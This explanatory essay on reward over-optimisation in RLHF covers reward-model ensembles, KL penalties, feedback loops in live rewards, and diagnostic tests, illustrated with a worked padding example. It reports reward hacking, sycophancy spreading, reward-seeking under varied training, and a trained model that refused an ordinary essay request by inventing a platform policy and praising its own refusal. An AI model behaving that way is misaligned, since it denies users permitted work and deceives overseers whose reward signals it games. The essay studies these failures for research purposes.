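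Suppose five reward models all score a concise answer at 0.4. Four of them score a padded answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at −1. The padded answer's mean score is 0.6, so it wins when scores are averaged. Its variance is 0.64, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 0.28 and it loses. Its lowest score is −1, so it also loses under the worst-case rule.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

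The best-of-n experiments used n up to 12,500. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered performance.

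Disagreement between the reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance across their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards answers that some models overrated.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

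−β · log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average is over the reward models' scores r, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A looser KL penalty therefore calls for more caution about disagreement, which is reasonable because the policy has more room to exploit whichever model is wrong.

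Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members share. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the error of the average of k models has variance

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/k).

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring the variance below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the combined reward carry over to the gold reward when the two rewards are close enough, so shared errors, which averaging does not remove, limit what it can guarantee.

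*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the source of variety among reward models matters. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on standard test comparisons, but they often disagreed about which of a policy's new answers was best. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run.

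Reward model ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separately pretrained ensembles also showed the fewest declines under reinforcement learning, but pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one.

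Even these ensembles missed some obvious faults. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and reinforcement learning raised the share to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Reward models that disagree on answers close to their training data can still share the same errors on answers far from it.

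Cautious scoring can also fail when reward models' scores have different baselines. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. The worst-case rule would then always use that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

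### Why a moving reference can't contain a loop

All of these experiments kept the reward models fixed. In a closed loop, the reward can change every round, and it matters whether the KL penalty's reference changes too.

A penalty for diverging from the original model does limit a feedback loop to some extent. If no two answers can differ in reward by more than 1, the optimal policy can't multiply a behaviour's odds by more than e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight, however often the reward changes. With β = 0.5, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers can't exceed about 7%. With β = 0.1, it can reach 99.6%. A penalty strong enough to contain the behaviour would also block most useful changes.

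Even a KL limit lets the policy move further from the original model with every round if each round's reference is the model from the round before. Suppose the policy may move 10 nats from its current reference in each of four rounds. In the k-round formula of Gao and colleagues, the square roots of the KL distances add, so four rounds of √10 (about 3.16) total 12.65. The policy can therefore end up 160 nats (12.65²) from the original model without exceeding the limit in any round.

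The result is exact if scores are normally distributed under the original model and every round optimises the same reward. The KL divergence from the start then grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each round rewards something unrelated to the others, the divergences add, so four rounds of 10 nats each total only 40 nats. An amplifying loop is closer to the first case because it keeps pushing the same behaviour. Keeping four rounds that optimise the same reward within 10 nats overall would mean limiting each to about 0.6 nats.

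A moving reference also makes a habit harder to undo. Suppose the original model padded half its answers and the latest one pads 95%. With the latest model as the reference, the penalty for increasing padding to 99% is only 0.02 nats, while the penalty for returning to 50% is 0.83. A penalty meant to prevent drift then mostly preserves the drift that has already happened. Wolf and colleagues saw distance from the original model build up this way when each round continued from an earlier round's policy.

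Replacing the reference policy can still help when the reward is frozen. Ackermann and colleagues did this at regular intervals during single runs on Reddit summaries. Compared with a fixed reference policy, the resets raised the win rate against reference summaries by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models and hardly changed it for the fourth. In theory, i resets with penalty coefficient β have the same optimal policy as one run with β/i, but in practice no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think that continuing to train after the reward levelled off, before resetting, led the policy to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. Their experiment therefore supports resets as a way to use a fixed reward better, but it did not test whether resets can contain a feedback loop, because it had none.

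### The remedies compared

In the table, E marks entries based on experiments, and R marks entries based on reasoning, including mathematical proof. Earlier sections describe some of the experiments, and several used only one model or image generator.

| Remedy | Acts on | Fixed proxy | Live reward | Recycled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, original reference | Distance | Limits damage but can block improvement (E) | Delays collapse at best in majority-vote training (E) | Does not remove habits from the data (R) |
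| KL penalty, reference replaced each round | Distance | Can improve gold reward (E) | Does not limit total drift (R) | Does not limit total drift (R) |
| Early stopping | Distance | Avoids the decline if true checks locate the peak (E) | Works for majority votes with a few true answers (E) | Leaves habits that the model has already learned (R) |
| Exploration bonus | Distance | Keeps variety but leaves scores wrong (R) | Prevents collapse but does not correct a wrong majority (E) | Keeps more variety in the samples (R) |
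| Gradient penalty | Distance from steep regions | Improves accuracy under weak judges (E) | May leave a collapsed policy where it is (R) | No direct effect (R) |
| Reward cap | Proxy accuracy | Reduces over-optimisation (E) | Does not stop majority-vote collapse (E) | Slows selection (R) |
| Reward-model ensemble | Proxy accuracy | Removes errors that members don't share (E) | Helps only if members don't all follow the policy (R) | Slows selection for traits on which members disagree (R) |
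| Fresh labels from an independent judge | Proxy accuracy | Reduces over-optimisation over several rounds (E) | Replaces self-agreement with outside evidence (R) | Can turn selection against a habit (R) |
| Frozen reward or labels | Link to later rewards | Leaves errors in place (E) | Prevented majority-vote collapse in one comparison (E) | Does not stop repeated selection (E) |
| Filter on recycled outputs | Link to later data | No effect on the reward (R) | No effect on the reward (R) | Helps with faults the filter detects (E) |
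| Outside data in each training set | Link to later data | No effect on the reward (R) | No effect on the reward (R) | Slows or limits drift (E) |

Reward caps and gradient penalties do well against a fixed proxy but look weak against self-agreement. A majority-vote reward is already capped at 1, and a policy that answers 0 to every problem earns that maximum. Updates vanish once all the policy's responses agree, so the policy is also at a flat maximum, and a gradient penalty would not move it away. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that their method could favour a flat but incorrect maximum, though they did not see this in their experiments.

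The last column also explains why OpenAI had to filter creature words from its data as well as withdraw the Nerdy reward. Someone has to notice and identify a habit before it can be filtered out this way.

### Freezing or refreshing the reward

As the table shows, freezing the reward removes one possible feedback loop but leaves a fixed target for the model to exploit. Collecting fresh labels corrects the target but creates a feedback loop. The argument that developers can't get both benefits has four premises.

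1. A learned reward contains errors that enough optimisation will exploit.
2. A frozen reward keeps those errors for as long as training continues.
3. To find the errors that a policy is exploiting, developers need judgements of that policy's outputs.
4. Training the reward on those judgements makes it depend on the policy, which is a closed loop.

It follows that developers can't repair the reward where the current policy exploits it and also keep the reward independent of the policy.

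The first premise is well supported for reward models and language-model judges. It has less support for exact checks of numbers or proofs, where there may be very little to exploit. The second premise is true by definition, but what it describes does no harm if training stops before the errors matter.

The third premise is too strong. Developers can find some errors without the current policy by collecting more data in advance, which achieved most of the gain in Lin and colleagues' experiments. But advance data can't cover every exploit, and the premise holds for those that appear only after the policy has moved a long way.

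The fourth premise is true by definition, but the loop may correct errors instead of amplifying them, so the trade-off is milder than it first appears. Refreshing the proxy removes the guarantee that the policy can't affect its reward, and whether that does harm depends on how the policy affects it.

Working in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended, combines freezing the reward with refreshing it, and gives developers time to inspect new labels before the policy trains on them. Updates have to be frequent enough that the policy doesn't leave the range where the reward is accurate. But if raters' standards follow the model, more frequent updates also bring each shift in those standards into the reward sooner.

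### A judge that the policy cannot influence

The usual remedy is to update the reward using a source whose judgements don't depend on what earlier policies wrote. Such sources include a program that checks a calculation, an experiment that trains a model and measures the result, and a frozen gold model like the one in Wolf and colleagues' four rounds. Human raters qualify only as long as the model does not change their standards.

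If only some raters have grown used to padding, their labels can weaken the correction without reversing it. In the earlier padding example, unaffected raters chose the concise answer in 70% of mixed pairs, while raters used to padding chose it in 40%. If each group supplies half the labels, concise answers win 55% of comparisons and their reward advantage shrinks from 0.85 to 0.20. The reward model favours padding only when more than two-thirds of the labels come from the affected group. A modest number of affected raters would therefore do limited damage, but they could make correction much slower.

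Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that reasoned before scoring, and the model's scores from the gold judge rose very high. When they read the outputs, they found that the model had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay about habits, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing text, invented the policy's wording, and then praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave this answer the top score of 9.

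Training had not changed the gold judge, and rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick did not help. The outputs also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash when the judge was GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Fresh labels from either judge would have confirmed the mistake. A source of labels has to be hard to fool, as well as one the policy cannot influence between rounds.

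Exact checks are harder to exploit, but they cover only part of what people want from a language model. A policy trained with them can also concentrate on easy gains. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward and no gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group of problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest group kept rising slightly. No answer had exploited the checker, but the average reward did not show the decline on the hardest problems.

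Independent evidence can be expensive too. In an extreme case, Lin and colleagues estimated the cost of one run at more than $16 million. Pooling labels across rounds, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, adds more computation with each round. Over four rounds of equal size, the reward models process ten batches in total, compared with four if developers discard the old labels.

The evidence gives little support to the idea that developers can save money by labelling only the answers on which an ensemble disagrees. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing answers this way was no better than choosing them at random. Their ensembles shared a pretrained model, which may have made the disagreement less informative. This method would also miss errors that every member shares, such as the preference for lists. Checking what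 the policy has recently started to do more often is a better way to find shared errors, because it doesn't require any reward model to flag them.

Human raters who are more independent of the model tend to be less representative of its users. A developer could recruit raters who rarely use chatbots, or keep a panel away from the company's own models. Such raters would be less likely to have picked up a taste for the model's habits, but they would know less about what regular users need. If users come to want shorter answers because they have become skilled at asking follow-up questions, a sheltered panel would mistake this real change in needs for an error. The developer has to decide which changes in preference the reward should follow, and measuring the policy's influence on those preferences cannot settle that.

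## Telling the two failures apart, and why they are confused

To choose among these remedies, developers need to know which failure they have, but they can't tell from the usual training curves. In both failures the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, as happened with Shafayat and colleagues' live majority votes and Gao and colleagues' frozen reward models. The majority-vote collapse was more sudden, but Gao and colleagues warned that a capable policy might also start exploiting a frozen proxy abruptly.

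### Shared names

Researchers call both failures "reward hacking". Shafayat and colleagues use the term for the collapse they observed, and Mahmoud and colleagues use it for policies that exploited a fixed checker. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trains models in four games, each with a loophole, and groups proxy metrics with reward tampering and self-evaluation. A proxy metric can stay fixed while a policy exploits it, but tampering changes the reward, and self-evaluation makes the reward depend on the model.

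"Goodhart's law" is just as broad. Kwa and colleagues apply it to fixed reward models, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper on the law also covers feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings. People also use terms similar to "feedback loop" when nothing feeds back into the reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, for example, describes a "positive feedback cycle" in a model whose rewards never change. By contrast, when OpenAI described the goblin habit as a feedback loop, the model's outputs had entered later training data.

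Real pipelines often contain both failures, which makes it harder to use the terms precisely. Lin and colleagues call the danger in their system reward over-optimisation, citing Gao and colleagues. They write the real gain from a proposal as the predicted gain plus a bias. Between updates to the predictor's records, the average bias can change only because the policy's proposals change. At an update, it also changes because the records now include results from those proposals. The system therefore has a fixed proxy for dozens of training steps at a time and a closed loop over the whole run.

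### How traits spread under a fixed reward

Geodesic's model shows how a behaviour can gain on its rivals without earning more than they do. A policy chooses among a few actions, and each action has a logit, a number that sets its probability p. Training changes the logit at a rate proportional to

p · (r − average reward),

where r is the action's reward. If two actions earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger push.

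Suppose two actions each get a reward of 1 and a third gets 0, and their starting probabilities are 6%, 4% and 90%. By the time the third has fallen to 50%, the first has risen to 35% and the second to 15%. The log-odds of the first over the second are then growing more than five times as fast as at the start, although the two actions always get the same reward.

Developers can't always infer a changing reward from accelerating log-odds between two answers. The inference holds under natural policy gradient, the method in Hwang and Hwang's analysis, because equally rewarded answers keep the same odds, but it doesn't hold under the ordinary policy gradient in Geodesic's model.

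*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several training pipelines. Van der Weij and colleagues want to use these measurements to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

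The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues derived for language models, does similar accounting. Its full form is

change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

where s is again an answer's trait score and ω the factor by which an update changes its probability. The covariance is the effect described earlier, and the second term measures how far the scores of individual answers have changed. A padded answer is padded whichever version of the model wrote it, so for padding that term is zero, and the trait spreads only if training happens to favour the answers that contain it.

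In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, agreement with the user spread when the user's suggestions were right at least half the time. When they were right only 25% of the time, no better than a guess among four options, the models ended up with almost no tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Soubki and colleagues distinguish the spread of such traits from reward hacking, because a trait can spread even when the reward correctly specifies the task. The spread becomes over-optimisation only if the gold reward penalises the trait and therefore stalls or falls.

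Soubki and colleagues' equation explains a change after it has happened but doesn't forecast the next one. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

The earlier *Physics of RL* explains a similar prediction with a toy model. Suppose 1,000 training updates are split equally among environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 updates if there are 10 environments, and 10 updates if there are 100. A strategy that transfers perfectly benefits from all 1,000 in either case. In the model, training on enough different environments can therefore make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare, provided that it improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as the local tricks. The model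 makes some strong assumptions, such as that getting better at a task by one route never helps with the other.

None of this requires a closed loop, since the reward in each environment can stay fixed. Models trained this way also don't necessarily become reward-seekers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the open model Olmo 3 to try to reproduce an earlier finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and did not find the effect.

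### Is every loop a larger fixed objective?

One could object that the whole distinction depends on how we describe the system. The argument has four premises.

1. A live reward follows a rule that doesn't change, such as "score 1 for matching the majority".
2. Under that rule, every policy π has a definite average reward J(π) when its own outputs determine the scores.
3. Training on the live reward raises J.
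4. J is an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

If all four are true, training on a live reward is just over-optimisation of the fixed proxy J, and closed loops are not a separate failure. Shafayat and colleagues explain the collapse they observed in much this way. They point out that a policy can maximise their objective by giving the same response to every prompt, so enough training should lead to that solution.

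The first two premises hold for majority votes. They are less secure for human raters, because nobody knows how their tastes change, and a rater's taste may depend on every model they have used, not just the current one. If so, J would have to be a function of the whole history of policies.

The third premise is false in general. In Shafayat and colleagues' algorithm, as in most reinforcement learning, the system first computes the rewards and then updates the policy as if those rewards were constants. The update is meant to raise the score under the old rewards, but it may lower J, because J also depends on how the rewards will respond. This happened in the earlier example of readers who get used to a chatbot's style, where retraining lengthened the answers from 160 tokens to 180 and raised the loss, measured after readers had adapted, from 1,800 to 1,850.

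In some cases, J cannot be used to predict how training will change the policy. Suppose a judge compares each answer with another sample from the same policy, and prefers lists to plain prose, stories to lists, and plain prose to stories. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Every win for one sample is a loss for the other, so J is zero for every policy, and no change to the policy can raise it. Training still changes the policy, because when most answers are plain prose, lists win more often than they lose and so become more common. Stories then start to win, and after them plain prose again.

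J also leaves out the starting point. In the earlier example with three answers, always giving the same answer has the highest possible J, whichever answer it is. Which answer training settled on depended on which one began with the largest share. In Geodesic's model, a frozen reward can also produce this dependence when two answers tie for the highest reward. But if only one answer has the highest frozen reward, training in that model eventually reaches it from any starting point that gives it some probability.

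The objection still holds in some cases. For the three-answer reward, J is p₁² + p₂² + p₃², and its slope with respect to each probability is 2p. Training that treats the reward as constant uses a slope of p, which points in the same direction, so it does climb J, and the policy does over-optimise self-agreement. The objection also applies to reward design, since a rule that gives full marks for answering 0 to every problem is a bad target, however the policy came to give that answer. And if a developer completes many training runs and keeps the one with the highest final live reward, that selects for J directly, even if the individual updates do not.

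Even in those cases, the description in terms of J leaves out the fact that the policy changes its own labels. Developers need this fact to explain why freezing the labels prevented the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' comparison.

### Four tests

Since the curves look alike, developers have to intervene to find out whether a loop exists. Companies often intervene in ways that can't settle this. For example, OpenAI ended the sycophantic GPT-4o episode by restoring the previous model, which removed every possible cause at once.

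A causal graph helps to choose a better intervention. Redwood Research uses one to predict which patterns of reasoning a training process will select. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A closed loop would add an arrow to that graph from the agent's earlier outputs to the reward model or the training data. Each of these diagnostic tests either removes such an arrow or checks for its effects.

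| Test | If a fixed proxy is the cause | If an amplifying loop is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward and data, then keep training | Gold reward keeps falling | The decline slows or stops |
| Score early and late outputs with both the early and the late reward model | Both models give the same scores, and the early one already overrates the late outputs | The late model favours the behaviour more than the early one does |
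| Restart from a different initial policy | A given answer earns the same reward in both runs | A given answer earns different rewards in the two runs |
| Remove recycled outputs from one arm | No difference between the arms | The behaviour is rarer without them, if the loop runs through the data |

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company trains a chatbot in rounds. In each round, it trains the policy against the current reward model, has raters compare the new policy's answers, and refits the reward model to their choices. It also adds 10,000 of the policy's highest-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data for the next round. The share of padded answers grows from 10% at the start to 25% after round 2 and 70% after round 5. The proxy reward rises in every round, but a panel of people who don't use the chatbot prefers the round-5 policy to the round-2 policy in only 39% of comparisons.

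The company goes back to the round-2 checkpoint and repeats rounds 3 to 5 in four versions. The versions differ in whether the company keeps using R₂, the reward model from round 2, and whether it replaces the new recycled outputs with answers that people wrote in advance to the same prompts.

| Reward in rounds 3–5 | New recycled outputs | Padded answers after round 5 | Panel's preference over the round-2 policy |
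|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes | 70% | 39% |
| Live | No | 62% | 41% |
| Frozen at R₂ | Yes | 51% | 44% |
| Frozen at R₂ | No | 45% | 46% |

The last version freezes the reward and the data after round 2, so nothing the policy writes after that can change either. Padding still rises from 25% to 45%, and the panel still prefers the round-2 policy. If the score from R₂ also keeps rising, this is fixed-proxy over-optimisation. The other 25 points of padding appear only when the reward or the data can change in response to what the policy writes, so the chatbot has both failures.

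R₂ might have picked up its error from a loop in the first two rounds. The company can check this with the reward model it built before any of this training. If that model favours padding as strongly as R₂ does, the error predates the loop. Freezing can also remove a loop that was helping. When Lin and colleagues kept their records fixed, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. If a frozen run does worse than the live one, that suggests the loop was correcting errors. A short frozen run that does well may just have stopped before the policy found the proxy's errors.

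**Rescoring.** The company next takes a set of answers, each in a padded and a concise version, and scores them with R₂ and R₅, the reward model the policy trained against in round 5. R₂ scores the padded version 0.20 higher on average, and R₅ scores it 0.40 higher. Multiplying either difference by the share of a policy's answers that are padded gives the average reward that policy gets from padding under that reward model.

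| | Scored by R₂ | Scored by R₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Round-2 policy (25% padded) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Round-5 policy (70% padded) | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Between rounds 2 and 5, the reward from padding rose from 0.05 to 0.28. If we let s be the reward itself, the Price equation can split this rise into two parts. The policy's shift towards padding accounts for 0.09, the difference between the two rows under R₂. The change in the reward model accounts for 0.14, the difference between the two columns for the round-5 policy. If the reward model were frozen, the second part would be zero.

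The company has to score pairs because a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed baseline, so a higher average score could mean nothing. The scale can also change. If R₅ also doubles the gap between good and bad answers in pairs where padding plays no part, it has only stretched its scores. A reward can also change without the policy causing it. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* notes that modern post-training alternates between different reward functions and fine-tuning. If the company had planned to switch to a reward for thoroughness in round 4, R₅ would favour longer answers whatever the policy had written. Rescoring shows that the reward changed, but the company needs another test to find out why.

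The company restarts from an initial policy that pads only 1% of its answers and repeats all five rounds, with new raters assigned at random from the same pool. This policy ends up padding 8% of its answers, compared with 70% in the original run.

That difference is weak evidence, because the starting point also matters under a fixed reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, the model can solve only 80% of the problems, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, while cheating always earns 1. A policy that is equally likely to do either at first learns to cheat, but one that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly and turns to cheating only after much longer training. With small batches, even runs from the same starting point can end differently because of what the policy happened to sample early on.

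The rewards are more informative than the behaviour. After five rounds, the reward model's bias towards padding is 0.20 in the restarted run and 0.40 in the original. Both runs followed the same schedule, so a planned change can't explain the gap. If the gap persists across several runs from each starting point, the policy must have influenced its own reward.

The gap could still have either of two causes. Raters in the restarted run saw few padded answers, so their reward model had little chance to learn about padding. Alternatively, the raters in the original run may have come to like it. To find out, the company asks both groups to judge the same 1,000 pairs of padded and concise answers. The original raters choose the padded answer 60% of the time and the new raters 45%, so the original raters' standards have shifted. The loop could also have been corrective, because a reward model fitted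 to the new raters' judgments would score padded answers 0.20 lower than concise ones, which would have reversed the error in R₂.

When versions with the same reward are compared, recycling outputs adds 8 points of padding if the reward is live and 6 if it is frozen. Part of the larger effect may come from the raters, because a policy trained on padded answers gives them more padding to read. The raters can't have this effect when the reward is frozen, because new ratings don't change it.

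The 6 points may still overstate the effect of recycling. The replacement answers came from people, and if those people wrote concisely, training on their answers would itself have reduced the policy's padding. The human answers may also differ from the policy's in quality or tone. A fairer comparison would use the policy's own answers with the padding edited out.

No single remedy is enough here. If the company freezes the reward at R₂, padding still reaches at least 45%. If it keeps collecting labels from the same raters, they will go on rewarding padding. Labels from the second group would correct both the original error and the shift in taste, but the company would still have to remove the padded answers from its fine-tuning data.
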